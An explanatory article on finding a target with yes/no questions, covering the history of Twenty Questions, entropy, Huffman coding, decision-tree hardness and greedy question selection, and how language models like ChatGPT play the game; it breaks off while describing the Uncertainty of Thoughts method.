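# Narrowing a set of candidates with yes/no questions, and what happens when a language model asks them

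## Twenty Questions and the basic procedure

A person can identify one item among many by asking yes/no questions about it and crossing out the items that each answer rules out. Players of the parlour game Twenty Questions do this, and technicians do much the same when tracing a fault. Since late 2022, people have also given this task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

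Suppose one player has secretly picked an animal from a list of eight. A second player knows the list and may ask three questions. The table gives the true answer to each question for each animal.

| Animal | Is it a mammal? | Does it feed in water? | Is it heavier than a grown man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | yes | no | no |
| Horse | yes | no | yes |
| Otter | yes | yes | no |
| Blue whale | yes | yes | yes |
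| Sparrow | no | no | no |
| Ostrich | no | no | yes |
| Salmon | no | yes | no |
| Great white shark | no | yes | yes |

If the secret animal is the otter, the first answer is yes, and the mouse, horse, otter and blue whale remain. The second answer is also yes, which leaves the otter and the blue whale. The third is no, which leaves only the otter.

The player who asks is the questioner and the player who replies is the answerer. The target is the right answer, here the otter. The candidate set is the list of answers still possible at a given turn, and in this game it shrinks from eight animals to four, then two, then one. A question's split is how it divides the current candidate set into animals with a yes answer and animals with a no answer. All three questions in the table split the set evenly.

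The questioner lists the candidates, asks a question, discards every candidate that doesn't fit the answer, and asks again, until one candidate is left or the questions run out. In the children's board game *Guess Who?*, each player has a tray of 24 cartoon faces and flips down the ones that an answer excludes.

Three questions are enough for eight animals because three yes/no answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different patterns, and each animal in the table has its own pattern. Two questions give only four patterns, so some animals would share a pattern and the answers couldn't tell them apart. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. An answer that halves a set of equally likely candidates carries one bit. Finding one of eight equally likely animals takes three bits, and finding one of n equally likely candidates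 takes log₂ n bits, a quantity called the entropy.

Each additional question doubles the number of candidates a questioner can tell apart. Ten questions that each halve the candidates can pick out one item from 1,024, and twenty can pick out one from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Asking about the same million items one by one would take about 524,000 questions on average. If the rules count the winning guess as one of the twenty questions, only nineteen are left for halving, and the limit falls to 524,288 items.

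The procedure assumes that the target was on the original list and that every answer is true of it. If no candidates remain, at least one of these assumptions is false, but you can't tell which from the empty set alone.

### From the dinner party to television

The English writer Hannah More described the game in a letter to her sister of 7 February 1786, printed in the *Memoirs of Hannah More*. At a small London party, she and a Mrs Fielding taught "the play of twenty questions" to the painter Sir Joshua Reynolds and to Lord Palmerston. They picked "little obscure insignificant things" from ancient history and puzzled both men thoroughly. Lord North, the former prime minister, overheard and wanted to try. He used up his twenty questions without coming near the answer, the earthen lamp of the philosopher Epictetus. He then complained of his own stupidity, because he had quoted the lamp in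 the House of Commons the night before. North knew of the lamp, but nobody had given him a list of candidates, and presumably he never thought of it as a possibility.

Parikh and Gupta (2021), in *Reversing the Twenty Questions Game*, describe a nineteenth-century rule book for the game that provides for umpires to settle disputes and a captain to speak for each side. On Sundays, players had to choose a person or thing mentioned in the Bible. In the variant "animal, vegetable or mineral", the answerer announces one of those three categories before the first question, so the questioner starts with fewer candidates without using a question.

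In a 1901 manuscript on how to choose which hypothesis to test first, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce estimated that fewer than a million objects are well known to all educated people. Twenty questions would therefore always be enough to identify one of them if each question exactly halved the possibilities. He wrote that twenty skilful hypotheses could find out "what two hundred thousand stupid ones might fail to do". He advised breaking a hypothesis into its smallest logical parts and testing them one at a time. He thought physicists could have saved half a century of work on light by first asking whether a ray is the same along its length, and then whether it is the same on all sides.

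In another manuscript, Peirce reasoned backwards from the number of questions to the number of objects. He observed that skilled players usually need all twenty questions, and inferred that the class of objects people choose from must contain close to 2²⁰ members, or about a million. This inference holds only if real players halve the set every time. Players whose questions split the set less evenly will use up twenty questions on a much smaller collection. A million is the most objects that twenty answers can separate, but it is a poor estimate of how many objects people actually choose from.

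The physicist John Platt recommended nearly the same loop to working scientists in *Strong Inference*, a 1964 article. The scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carries it out to get a clean result, and repeats the process on the possibilities that remain. Platt compared this to climbing a tree and taking the left or right branch at each fork. Unlike the list of eight animals, the scientist's list can grow as well as shrink, because each round adds new sub-hypotheses.

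In Hungary the game is called Barkochba, after Simon bar Kokhba, who led the Jewish revolt against Rome in the second century. According to the story behind the name, a spy reached bar Kokhba's camp after the Romans had cut out his tongue, and could answer questions only by nodding or shaking his head. The writer Frigyes Karinthy and his friends were playing the game in Budapest by 1911. Barkochba has no limit of twenty questions, so each side tries to use fewer than the other.

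Radio made the English version a mass entertainment. In the United States, the Mutual Broadcasting System began airing a panel show in February 1946, using subjects that listeners sent in, and the BBC followed a year later. American listeners submitted Winston Churchill's cigar more often than any other subject, which illustrates that people do not choose targets evenly from everything they know.

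Polish television ran its own show, *20 pytań*, in the 1960s, with a team of mathematicians among the contestants. Two of them reportedly stopped asking about the object and instead asked whether its name came before a given point in the alphabet. Each answer removed about half of the remaining dictionary, so seventeen questions are enough for a dictionary of 100,000 words, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The producers are said to have dropped the programme afterwards. The story comes from a Polish web article published in 2023, some sixty years after the event, and may be embellished. The method certainly works if the target has an agreed name and spelling, and it requires no other knowledge of the target.

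### Property questions and item guesses

Most players, especially children, do not search like that. In 1966 the psychologists Mosher and Hornsby used the twenty-questions task to study how children look for information, and sorted their questions into two types. "Does it have four legs?" is a property question, which asks about a feature that several candidates may share. "Is it the dog?" is an item guess, which tests one candidate directly. Psychologists call property questions "constraint-seeking" and item guesses "hypothesis-scanning." Researchers have also given children an event to explain, such as a man arriving late for work. Asking whether the delay had to do with his means of transport is then a property question, and asking whether he missed the bus is an item guess.

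Mosher and Hornsby found that children's questions changed greatly between the ages of six and eleven, with the younger children relying overwhelmingly on item guesses. Later studies replicated the result, and in 1977 Siegler wrote about the game in *Child Development* as a form of problem solving. Herwig (1982) found that item guesses made up about 90% of first graders' questions and 83% of second graders' in a traditional version of the game. By the age of ten, children mostly ask about properties.

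An item guess is a lopsided split, with one candidate on the yes side and all the others on the no side. Among eight equally likely animals, it succeeds one time in eight and otherwise removes only one animal. Guessing the animals one by one takes 4.4 questions on average, against three for the halving questions in the table, and the gap widens quickly as the list grows. An item guess can still be a good question, because it is an even split when only two candidates remain or when one candidate in a longer list is as likely as all the rest together.

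Children seem to adjust their questions to how likely each candidate is. In *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (2015), Ruggeri and Lombrozo had participants in three age groups (7 to 8, 9 to 11, and 17 to 18) ask questions to find the cause of an event. The older groups relied less on item guesses, as in earlier work. But every age group asked more property questions when an item guess was least likely to succeed, for example when all the possible causes were equally likely. So a count of item guesses, whether by a person or a machine, is hard to interpret without knowing how probable each candidate was when the player asked.

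### Programs that play from stored answers

One of the earliest computer versions, a short program published in *101 BASIC Computer Games* (1973), played with animals only. Its tree of questions starts with one question, "Does it swim?", and two animals, a fish and a bird. After a wrong guess, the program prompts the player for the right animal and a question that distinguishes it from the guess, then stores both at that point in the tree. The tree can grow large, but its shape depends on the order in which players teach it, so its questions may split the animals very unevenly. A single wrong answer also sends the program down the wrong branch for the rest of the game.

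The Canadian inventor Robin Burgener began 20Q in 1988. It picks questions and makes guesses using an artificial neural network, a program that adjusts numerical connection strengths as it receives examples. Players can answer "unknown" or "sometimes" as well as yes or no, and 20Q uses their answers in later games. It therefore stores what players believe, which may differ from the facts. It can still guess "horse" when a player who is thinking of a horse says it is not an animal. A program that eliminated every candidate after one conflicting answer could not do that, so 20Q must be weighing answers as evidence.

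Akinator, which the French company Elokence released in 2007, is best known for guessing real and fictional characters. It accepts "probably", "probably not" and "don't know" as well as "yes" and "no", and it learns from past players which questions work well. After several wrong guesses, it asks for the target's name and adds it to its database. Elokence has not published the method.

Parikh and Gupta tested their programs by having them answer Akinator's questions. In one trial the target was a cheetah and the program answered largely at random. Akinator settled on Sharktopus, a film monster, with a stated probability above 80%, and the cheetah never appeared among its leading guesses. When too many of the random answers were vague, Akinator tended to guess a stored entry for a person who plays randomly. A more serious version of the program looked up relevant passages in Wikipedia and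 used them to answer yes or no. When asked whether the cheetah still exists, it retrieved a passage about a racing car called the Cheetah, which went out of production in 1966, and answered no, after which Akinator began to consider dinosaurs as candidates.

All three guessing programs depend on questions and answers that people supplied, so they cannot name a target that nobody has entered. In a 2001 paper on classifying documents, Nagy and Seth wondered whether anyone could give a system enough questions to play a decent game, or whether it would need to be able to make up its own. Noever and McKee (2023) quote that passage in *Chatbots as Problem Solvers* and offer ChatGPT as the answer.

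### What a language model brings to the game

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same model with the same instructions may open one game with "Is it alive?" and the next with "Is it man-made?".

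The model's input includes the conversation so far, so after a yes to "Is it a mammal?", a question about feathers becomes unlikely and one about hooves more likely. This can make the model appear to narrow the candidates, but the process doesn't require it to write down a list or cross items out. A user who wants those steps has to ask for them or add a separate program that performs them.

A user sets a language model's task with a prompt, an instruction written in ordinary words. The user can tell the model to think of an object and answer questions about it, to guess what the user has in mind, to list fifty animals that fit the answers so far, to write ten possible next questions, or to pick the best question from a list. The same model can do every job in the loop, and can do several of them in one game.

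Noever and McKee tried this with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. In some games ChatGPT answered questions about an object that a human had supplied, in others it asked the questions, and in one game two separate ChatGPT sessions played each other. They also had it guess emotions such as jealousy and calm. They report correct guesses in 94% of the sixteen games, after about twelve questions on average. That figure combines games in which ChatGPT had different roles, and the targets were mostly everyday ones such as a dog, an oven and the city of Boston. In the five games where it questioned a human about an object or a place, it found the target four times. In the other game, it said at question fourteen that it had run out of questions and guessed a paper clip, when the answer was a hammer. The two sessions that played each other needed seventeen questions to reach "chicken".

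## Why even splits are preferred

Whether seventeen questions is a lot for identifying a chicken depends on the fewest that could have been enough. That minimum can refer to the worst case or to the average over many games. An even split means an equal number of candidates on each side if the goal is to limit the worst case, and about the same total probability on each side if the goal is a low average.

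### The unluckiest game

An answerer who wants the game to last as long as possible could start without a target and answer each question in whichever way leaves more candidates. The answers never contradict each other, because some candidate always fits them all. The questioner can't tell this game from one against an honest player who happened to pick an awkward target. Computer scientists call such an opponent an adversary. In Temple University's *Adversary Argument*, a set of lecture slides, the adversary's only constraint is to stay consistent.

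The larger side always has at least half the candidates, so at least n/2ᵏ of the original n remain after k questions. The questioner can be sure of the target only when one candidate is left, which requires 2ᵏ to be at least n. The adversary can therefore force at least log₂ n questions, rounded up to a whole number.

For 1,000 candidates, log₂ n is 9.97, so the bound is ten questions. Splitting as evenly as possible achieves it, shrinking the set from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Opening with a split of 300 against 700 raises the total to eleven. The split has to be close to even, but often not exactly even. Opening with 488 against 512 keeps the total at ten, because nine more questions can narrow 512 (2⁹) candidates to one.

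Counting the possible patterns of answers, as with the eight animals, gives the same bound. Lecture notes from UC Santa Cruz give an example in which a procedure has to tell six possible verdicts apart, which takes up to three questions. The plan in the notes reaches two verdicts after two questions and the other four after three, an average of 2.67.

No method of choosing questions can beat the bound for every target, though a lucky guess can beat it in a single game.

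### Entropy

An ordinary answerer picks a target and sticks to it. Some targets are more popular than others, as Churchill's cigar was on American radio. The questioner's belief is the probability he or she gives to each candidate. Because a long search matters less for a rare target than for a common one, the questioner aims to reduce the average number of questions.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, studied the same problem in telegraphy. Telegraph operators send a single dot for E, the commonest letter in English, and longer sequences for rare letters such as Q, X and Z, which saves time on average. To work out how much time a code could save, Shannon needed a measure of how uncertain the receiver is about the next message. He required three things of it:

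- It should change smoothly as the probabilities change.
- When all the possibilities are equally likely, it should grow with their number.
- If someone makes a choice in two stages, the uncertainty of the whole choice should equal that of the first stage plus the average uncertainty of the second.

Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. He called the quantity entropy:

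H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the candidates, and the unit is the bit, a term Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. The quantity −log₂ p is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p, so it is 1 for a probability of one half, 2 for a quarter and 3 for an eighth. Entropy, H, is the average of this quantity over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. For eight equally likely animals, the quantity is 3 for each animal, so H is 3 bits, which matches the log₂ n rule.

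Entropy is zero only when one candidate is certain. For a given number of candidates, entropy is highest when they are all equally likely, and moving any two probabilities closer together raises it.

Shannon illustrated the third requirement with three possibilities that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A fair coin toss selects the first possibility half the time. Otherwise, a second choice selects one of the other two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin toss contributes 1 bit, and the second choice contributes 0.918 bits half the time, for a total of 1.459 bits. Putting the three probabilities directly into the formula gives the same total.

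Shannon thought this proof only made the definition plausible, and that its real justification would come from its consequences. One consequence is that a questioner can closely estimate how many questions a search will take.

### What one answer is worth

Let p be the probability that the answer to a question is yes, which is the total probability of the candidates on the yes side. If the answerer is truthful, the answer depends only on the target. Choosing a target is therefore equivalent to choosing the answer first, with probability p for yes and 1 − p for no, and then choosing a candidate from that side. By Shannon's third requirement,

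H = h(p) + p × H(yes side) + (1 − p) × H(no side)

where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of the answer itself. The last two terms in the first equation are the entropy that will remain after the question, averaged over the two possible answers. The expected information gain of a question is the average fall in entropy that it will bring. Subtracting the last two terms from H leaves h(p), so the expected gain of a truthful yes/no question is exactly h(p). The subject of the question makes no difference, and neither does the number of candidates. Only the probability of a yes matters.

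The table shows the gain for different splits of 1,000 equally likely candidates.

| Candidates on the yes side and the no side | Bits gained if the answer is yes | Bits gained if the answer is no | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 and 600 | 1.322 | 0.737 | 0.971 |
| 300 and 700 | 1.737 | 0.515 | 0.881 |
| 100 and 900 | 3.322 | 0.152 | 0.469 |
| 1 and 999 | 9.966 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

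A question's expected information gain is highest when it splits the candidates evenly, and it falls slowly at first as the split becomes less even. A 40/60 split loses only about 0.03 bits, so searching for an exact half has little benefit. The loss becomes severe when the split is more uneven than about 10/90.

The last row is a guess at a single item. It hits once in a thousand tries, and the other 999 times the questioner learns almost nothing. Such guesses are tempting because a hit gains nearly ten bits and ends the game. They also raise the average number of questions. The best plan for 1,000 equally likely candidates takes 9.976 questions on average. Guessing one item first and then following the best plan for the other 999 takes 10.965, because the guess uses one question and shortens the rest of the search by only about a hundredth of a question on average.

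Expected gain is an average, and a particular answer can leave the questioner less certain than before. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.9 and eight others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 0.77 bits. If the questioner asks about the most likely candidate and the answer is no, eight equally likely candidates remain and the entropy rises to 3 bits. The question was still worth asking, because it had a 90% chance of ending the search. Shannon showed that, on average, learning one fact never increases the uncertainty about another.

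A strict limit on questions can change which question is best. If eight equally likely animals remain and the last question must be the final guess, naming one animal wins one time in eight, while asking a question that splits them four and four gains a full bit of information but always loses. Expected information gain measures progress towards identifying the target, which isn't always the same as the chance of naming it before the questions run out.

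### Halving the probability

Suppose the answerer is a child who likes dogs. From earlier games, the questioner knows that the child picks the dog with probability 0.4, the cat and the horse with probability 0.2 each, and the otter and the salmon with probability 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.12 bits, a little below the 2.32 bits it would be if all five animals were equally likely.

"Does it feed in water?" splits the five animals two to three, the most even split possible by count. But the otter and the salmon have a combined probability of only 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.722 bits. "Is it the dog?" separates one animal from four, but it splits the probability 0.4 to 0.6, so its expected gain is 0.971 bits. If the child picked all five animals equally often, the two gains would be swapped. The questioner should therefore try to halve the probability, which can be done by counting items when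 they are equally likely.

A complete plan specifies the first question and the next question after every possible series of answers. Computer scientists draw such a plan as a decision tree. The first question is at the top, each question has a yes branch and a no branch, and every path ends at a candidate. A candidate's depth is the number of questions on the path to it. The average number of questions is the sum of each candidate's depth multiplied by its probability.

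A decision tree is also a code, because writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns the answers that lead to each candidate into a string of digits. Finding the best questioning plan is therefore the same problem as finding the shortest code for a set of messages. Shannon described a top-down method by the engineer Robert Fano, which is to list the messages in order of probability, split the list into two parts of nearly equal probability, and keep splitting each part this way until every part contains one message. The resulting codes are good but not always the best.

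### Huffman's method

*Huffman Coding*, a 2019 survey by Moffat, recounts how the best method came about. In 1951 Fano told his class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that students who solved a coding problem for a term paper could skip the final exam. He didn't mention that the problem was unsolved or that he had been working on it himself. David Huffman, one of the students, tried for months, gave up a few days before the exam and threw his notes in the bin. The next morning he realised they contained the way to a solution. His 1952 paper, *A Method for the Construction of Minimum-Redundancy Codes*, gives a procedure that always makes the average number of digits as small as possible.

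Huffman's method works from the bottom up. It repeatedly joins the two least likely items into a group and then treats that group as a single item. For the five animals, it goes as follows:

1. The otter and the salmon are the least likely, at 0.1 each. Joining them makes a group with probability 0.2.
2. The cat, the horse and the new group now tie at 0.2. Joining the cat and the horse makes a group with probability 0.4.
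3. The items are now the dog at 0.4, the cat and horse at 0.4, and the otter and salmon at 0.2. Joining the two pairs makes a group with probability 0.6.
4. Only the dog and the group of four remain, and joining them completes the tree.

The questioner reads the joins in reverse, so the last join becomes the first question, "Is it the dog?" If the answer is no, the next question is "Does it feed in water?" If that answer is yes, "Is it a mammal?" separates the otter from the salmon. If it is no, "Is it heavier than a grown man?" separates the horse from the cat.

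The dog takes one question and every other animal takes three, so the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. Adding the probabilities of the joined groups gives the same result: 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2. This works because each join corresponds to one question, and the group's probability is the chance that a game reaches that question.

The method gives the lowest average number of questions because the best tree can't place a likely candidate deeper than a less likely one. If it did, swapping them would lower the average. The two least likely candidates can therefore go at the end of the longest branch, where the last question separates them. Every earlier question has the same answer for both, so they can be joined into one item for the rest of the plan. This leaves the same problem with one fewer item, and the argument applies again.

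Ties can lead to different trees with the same average. At the second step, the questioner could have joined the horse to the otter and salmon instead. One resulting tree reaches the dog after one question, the cat after two, the horse after three and the other two animals after four. Its average is also 2.2, but its longest game is longer. Moffat notes that breaking ties by joining single items before groups keeps the longest game as short as possible among the best trees.

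The strategy with the lowest average number of questions may not have the lowest maximum, even without ties. Take eight candidates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/128, with the last value used twice. Asking about them one at a time, from most to least likely, takes just under two questions on average and seven at worst. Halving the number of candidates with each question always takes three. Asking in order is therefore better for minimizing the total number of questions over many games, but a player who is allowed only three questions is better off halving.

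Choosing the most even split at each turn does not always produce the best tree, because a perfectly even first split can leave uneven splits for later. With the five animals, "Is it the dog or the otter?" divides the probability exactly in half and gains a full bit, which is more than "Is it the dog?" gains. But the best plan that starts with the even split takes 2.3 questions on average, compared with 2.2 for the best tree. After a yes, the questioner has to use a whole question to separate the dog from the otter, and that question gains only 0.722 bits because the dog is four times as likely.

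### How close the average comes to the entropy

The child's choice has an entropy of 2.12 bits, and the best plan takes 2.2 questions. The two numbers are always close. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, give the classical result in this form:

H ≤ best average number of questions < H + 1

The lower limit follows from the gain formula. The questioner starts with H bits of uncertainty and must end with none. No question gains more than one bit on average, so the average number of questions cannot be less than H. In the dog lover's tree, the first question gains 0.971 bits. Sixty per cent of games reach the second, which gains 0.918 bits, and the questions at the bottom gain one bit each. Weighted by how often games reach them, these gains add up to H, which is 2.12 bits. The tree needs an average of 0.08 more questions than this limit because two of its splits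 are uneven.

The average equals H only when every question in the tree is an even split, which requires each probability to be a power of one half, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. Shannon gave an example with four letters whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, and asking about the letters in order takes 1.75 questions on average.

The upper limit comes from a simple but usually wasteful plan that places each candidate at a depth of log₂(1/p), rounded up. The dog gets depth 2, the cat and the horse 3, and the otter and the salmon 4. A candidate at depth d takes a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the room in a tree, so a set of depths is possible when the fractions add to no more than 1. Rounding up ensures this, because each fraction is then no larger than the candidate's probability, and the probabilities add to 1. Rounding up also adds less than one question to each depth,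 so the average stays below H + 1. For the five animals, the plan takes 2.8 questions on average, and Huffman's method always does at least as well.

The gap between the entropy and the average number of questions under the best plan can be almost a whole question. With two candidates at 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.011 bits, but being certain still takes one question. Gaps this large occur only when one candidate is much more likely than the rest. The information theorist Robert Gallager showed that the gap is at most the probability of the most likely candidate plus about 0.086, a bound that Gill and Wu (2010) use in their own proof in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*. So if no candidate has a probability above 1%, the best plan's average is within a tenth of a question of the entropy.

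These averages assume that the questioner knows the true probabilities. Dagan and colleagues point out that every tree fits one set of probabilities perfectly, in which a candidate at depth d has probability 1/2ᵈ. The tree that begins with "Is it the dog?" would be perfect for a child who picks the dog half the time and each of the other four animals one time in eight. The further the real probabilities are from the ones a tree fits, the more questions it wastes. If the child picks all five animals equally often, this tree takes 2.6 questions on average, while the best tree takes 2.4.

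Gill and Wu also studied the parlour game's rule that the questioner must name the object and hear a yes. Huffman's trees don't follow this rule, because they can end with a no that leaves only one candidate. Gill and Wu proved that the best average under the rule is still between H and H + 1, but the best plan may change. With four candidates, guessing them one by one, most likely first, never takes more questions on average than starting with a two-two split. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, guessing takes 2.3 questions on average and splitting takes 2.4. For the dog lover's five animals, guessing in order also takes 2.3, and no plan does better. The advantage of guessing disappears as lists grow. With eight equally likely candidates, halving takes 3.5 questions on average under this rule and guessing takes 4.5.

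### Four assumptions

The claim that a questioner can always find the target in fewer than H + 1 questions on average depends on four assumptions:

- The target is in the candidate set, as the basic procedure already requires. A language model that writes the list may leave it out.
- The questioner can ask about any subset of the candidates. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, note that Huffman's method may draw on all 2ⁿ subsets of n candidates. Five animals have 32 subsets, which make fifteen different useful questions, since asking about the dog and asking about the other four amount to the same thing. Twenty candidates allow 524,287, and most of these have no natural wording. With fewer questions to choose from, the best average can rise above H + 1.
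- Every answer is true, which the basic procedure also requires.
- All questions cost the same. A doctor who can ask about a symptom for nothing or order an expensive scan should compare what each gains with what it costs. A cheap 20/80 question may then be a better choice than an expensive even one.

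## When no even split can be asked

A questioner who may ask about any group of animals can find one among eight in three questions. If the rules allow only item guesses, such as "Is it the mouse?", an unlucky questioner hears no seven times and finds the target by elimination. With n candidates, the worst case is n − 1 questions, so a list of 1,000 can take 999 instead of ten.

Most real sets of questions lie between these extremes, and the average number of questions needed can be far lower than the worst case. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), Dasgupta describes a puzzle in which a hidden line separates m points on a circle into positive and negative ones, and the questioner can ask about only one point at a time. If every point is negative, the questioner must ask about all of them, because the last could still be the only positive one. But if every division of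 the points is equally likely, the average number of questions grows only in proportion to log m.

Even the average number of questions can be far above the entropy. If two bulbs in a string of 100 are faulty, they could be any of 4,950 pairs, which is an entropy of 12.3 bits. Finding them by testing one bulb at a time takes about 67 tests on average, whatever the order. Dasgupta proved that every plan for a puzzle of this kind needs at least m/8 questions on average, where m is the number of bulbs.

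### Why the best tree is hard to find

Huffman's method finds the best tree when the questioner can ask about any subset. With a fixed list of questions, the questioner may be unable to use that tree. In the dog lover's game, for example, the tree needs a question that separates the cat and the horse from the otter and the salmon, and the list may not include one.

In the general task, we are given a table like the one for the eight animals, with a row for each candidate and a column for each allowed question, and we want the tree with the lowest average number of questions. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, showed that this is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems, including scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the running time grows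 no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, notes that minimizing the worst case is just as hard. A computer can still solve small tables by trying every tree, but larger tables soon have too many trees to try.

### The one-step rule

A practical alternative is to ask the allowed question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, and repeat after each answer. This one-step rule maximizes the expected information gain of the next question without planning later ones. Computer scientists also call it generalized binary search.

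Dasgupta proved a limit on how badly the rule can do. If the best tree takes Q questions on average, the rule takes at most

4 × Q × ln(1/p_min)

where p_min is the probability of the least likely candidate and ln is the natural logarithm. For n equally likely candidates, the rule's average is at most 4 ln n times the best possible.

The proof measures each question by how much of the original probability it removes on average. With eight equally likely animals, "Is it the mouse?" removes 1/8 of the probability when the answer is no and 7/8 when it is yes, an average of 0.22. If only the mouse and the otter remain, the same question removes 1/8 either way. The average for a given question never rises as candidates drop out. Expected information gain can rise, as it does here from 0.54 bits to 1 bit.

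If the best tree is short, some question must remove a lot at the start, roughly 1/Q of the probability, because no question removes more later than it would now. The one-step rule picks a question at least that good. If every question removes about 1/Q of what is left, about (1 − 1/Q)ᵏ remains after k questions, and this falls below p_min after about Q × ln(1/p_min) questions. The factor of 4 covers complications this sketch leaves out, such as one candidate being more likely than all the others together.

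The guarantee relies on the earlier assumptions about the target, the answers and the effort each question takes. Any two candidates must also differ in their answer to at least one allowed question, and the average is over the same probabilities the questioner used to judge the splits.

Even under these conditions, the guarantee is weak. For 1,000 equally likely candidates, 4 ln n is 27.6, so if the best tree takes ten questions on average, the guarantee allows the rule 276. It has to be loose because it covers every possible list of questions, including lists on which the rule does very badly. Dasgupta constructed one such list for 2k + 1 candidates of very unequal probability. The best tree takes fewer than three questions on average, while the rule takes at least k/2, which is fifty when there are 201 candidates.

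Very small values of p_min weaken the guarantee further. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) describes an earlier remedy, raising the smallest probabilities to roughly 1/n² before applying the rule. This keeps the excess over the best tree proportional to log n. The paper's own guarantee is weaker, with a factor of (ln(1/p_min) + 1)², but its proof extends more easily to questions with different costs or more than two answers.

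For equally likely candidates, *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) reduced the factor to a constant times log n / log Q. The rule therefore comes closer to the best tree when the available questions are worse. With a million candidates, log n / log Q is 4.6 if the best tree takes 20 questions and 2 if it takes 1,000.

No fast method can guarantee much more in general, unless every problem of this kind turns out to be easy. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) summarizes the known limits. No fast method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log n for the worst case, or for the average when probabilities or costs are unequal. The exception is the average case with equal probabilities, equal costs and a fixed number of possible answers. Li and colleagues report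 that even in that case, guaranteeing a factor below 4 is NP-hard.

Szyfelbein also proposes choosing questions in groups. The method finds a group with a low total cost whose combined answers are sure to remove a large share of the candidates, asks its questions one by one until that share is gone, and then forms a new group. This helps when no single question removes many candidates. The method's worst-case cost stays below 3.65 log₂ n times the lowest possible and, for equally likely candidates, its average cost stays below 7.3 log₂ n times the lowest possible. Dasgupta's factor for the average is smaller, about 2.8 log₂ n, but Szyfelbein's method handles unequal costs and limits both the average and the worst case.

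### When the rule stays close to log₂ n

All these guarantees compare the rule with the best tree, which may itself be long. Nowak looked for conditions under which the rule always finishes within a constant multiple of log₂ n. He found two that are enough together:

- It is possible to get from any question to any other through a chain in which neighbouring questions have different answers for at most k candidates.
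- There is a way of drawing questions at random so that each candidate has a yes answer about half the time. A number c measures how far this fails, from 0 for a perfect balance to 1 for none.

For some questions in the chain, the answer is yes for most candidates, and for others it is no for most. The number of yes answers changes by at most k from one question to the next, so some question must split the candidates nearly evenly until few are left. Nowak's limit on the number of questions is log n / log(1/λ), rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2).

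Asking whether a name comes before a given point in the alphabet satisfies both conditions. Moving the point past one name changes the answer for one candidate, so k is 1, and c is 0. The limit for 1,000 names is 18 questions, but the rule needs only ten. Item guesses satisfy the chain condition with k = 2, but they fail the balance condition badly because the answer for each candidate is no to every guess except one.

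The limit is only useful when k is small. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives several examples in which k grows at least as fast as the square root of n. With 1,000 candidates and k = 32, the limit becomes 232 questions. A person or model making up questions in ordinary language has no fixed list on which to check the conditions.

### Planning ahead

The one-step rule doesn't account for how a question affects the usefulness of later ones, so it led to a poor first question in the dog lover's game. The same can happen when all the candidates are equally likely. The eight animals in the first table each have a different combination of three traits: being a mammal, feeding in water and being heavier than a grown man. Suppose the questioner can ask about each trait and also ask, "Does it have at most one of these three traits?"

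The answer to this fourth question is yes for the sparrow, mouse, salmon and ostrich, and no for the other four. Each of the four questions splits the animals evenly and gains one bit, so the one-step rule ranks them equally. Asking about the three traits in turn always takes three questions.

Starting with the fourth question is worse. If the answer is yes, each trait belongs to only one of the four remaining animals. "Is it a mammal?" singles out the mouse, and if the answer is no, "Does it feed in water?" singles out the salmon. A final question about weight separates the ostrich from the sparrow. The mouse takes two questions, the salmon three and the other two animals four each, an average of 3.25. If the answer to the fourth question is no, the average is the same, because each trait is then missing from only one animal.

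The difference appears when we look two questions ahead. Two different trait questions gain 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The fourth question followed by a trait question gains 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 bits, because the trait question then splits the remaining candidates one against three.

Larger searches can have the same problem. In Dasgupta's example, the candidates form several dense clusters, each easy to search once the questioner has found the right one. Finding the right cluster first may be best, even if other questions would remove more candidates at first.

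Planning to the end of the game would always find the best tree, but the work multiplies with each level. With three questions to choose from at each point and two possible answers to each, looking three questions ahead already means considering 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions. Programs therefore usually look only a few questions ahead. Another approach is to train a model to favor questions that become useful several turns later.

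### Uncertainty of Thoughts

Tree search over questions written by a language model began with Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*. Their program works as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and the remaining candidates and writes several possible questions.
2. For each question, the model sorts the candidates into those with a yes answer and those with a no answer.
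3. The model writes follow-up questions for each side and sorts again, until the tree is three questions deep.
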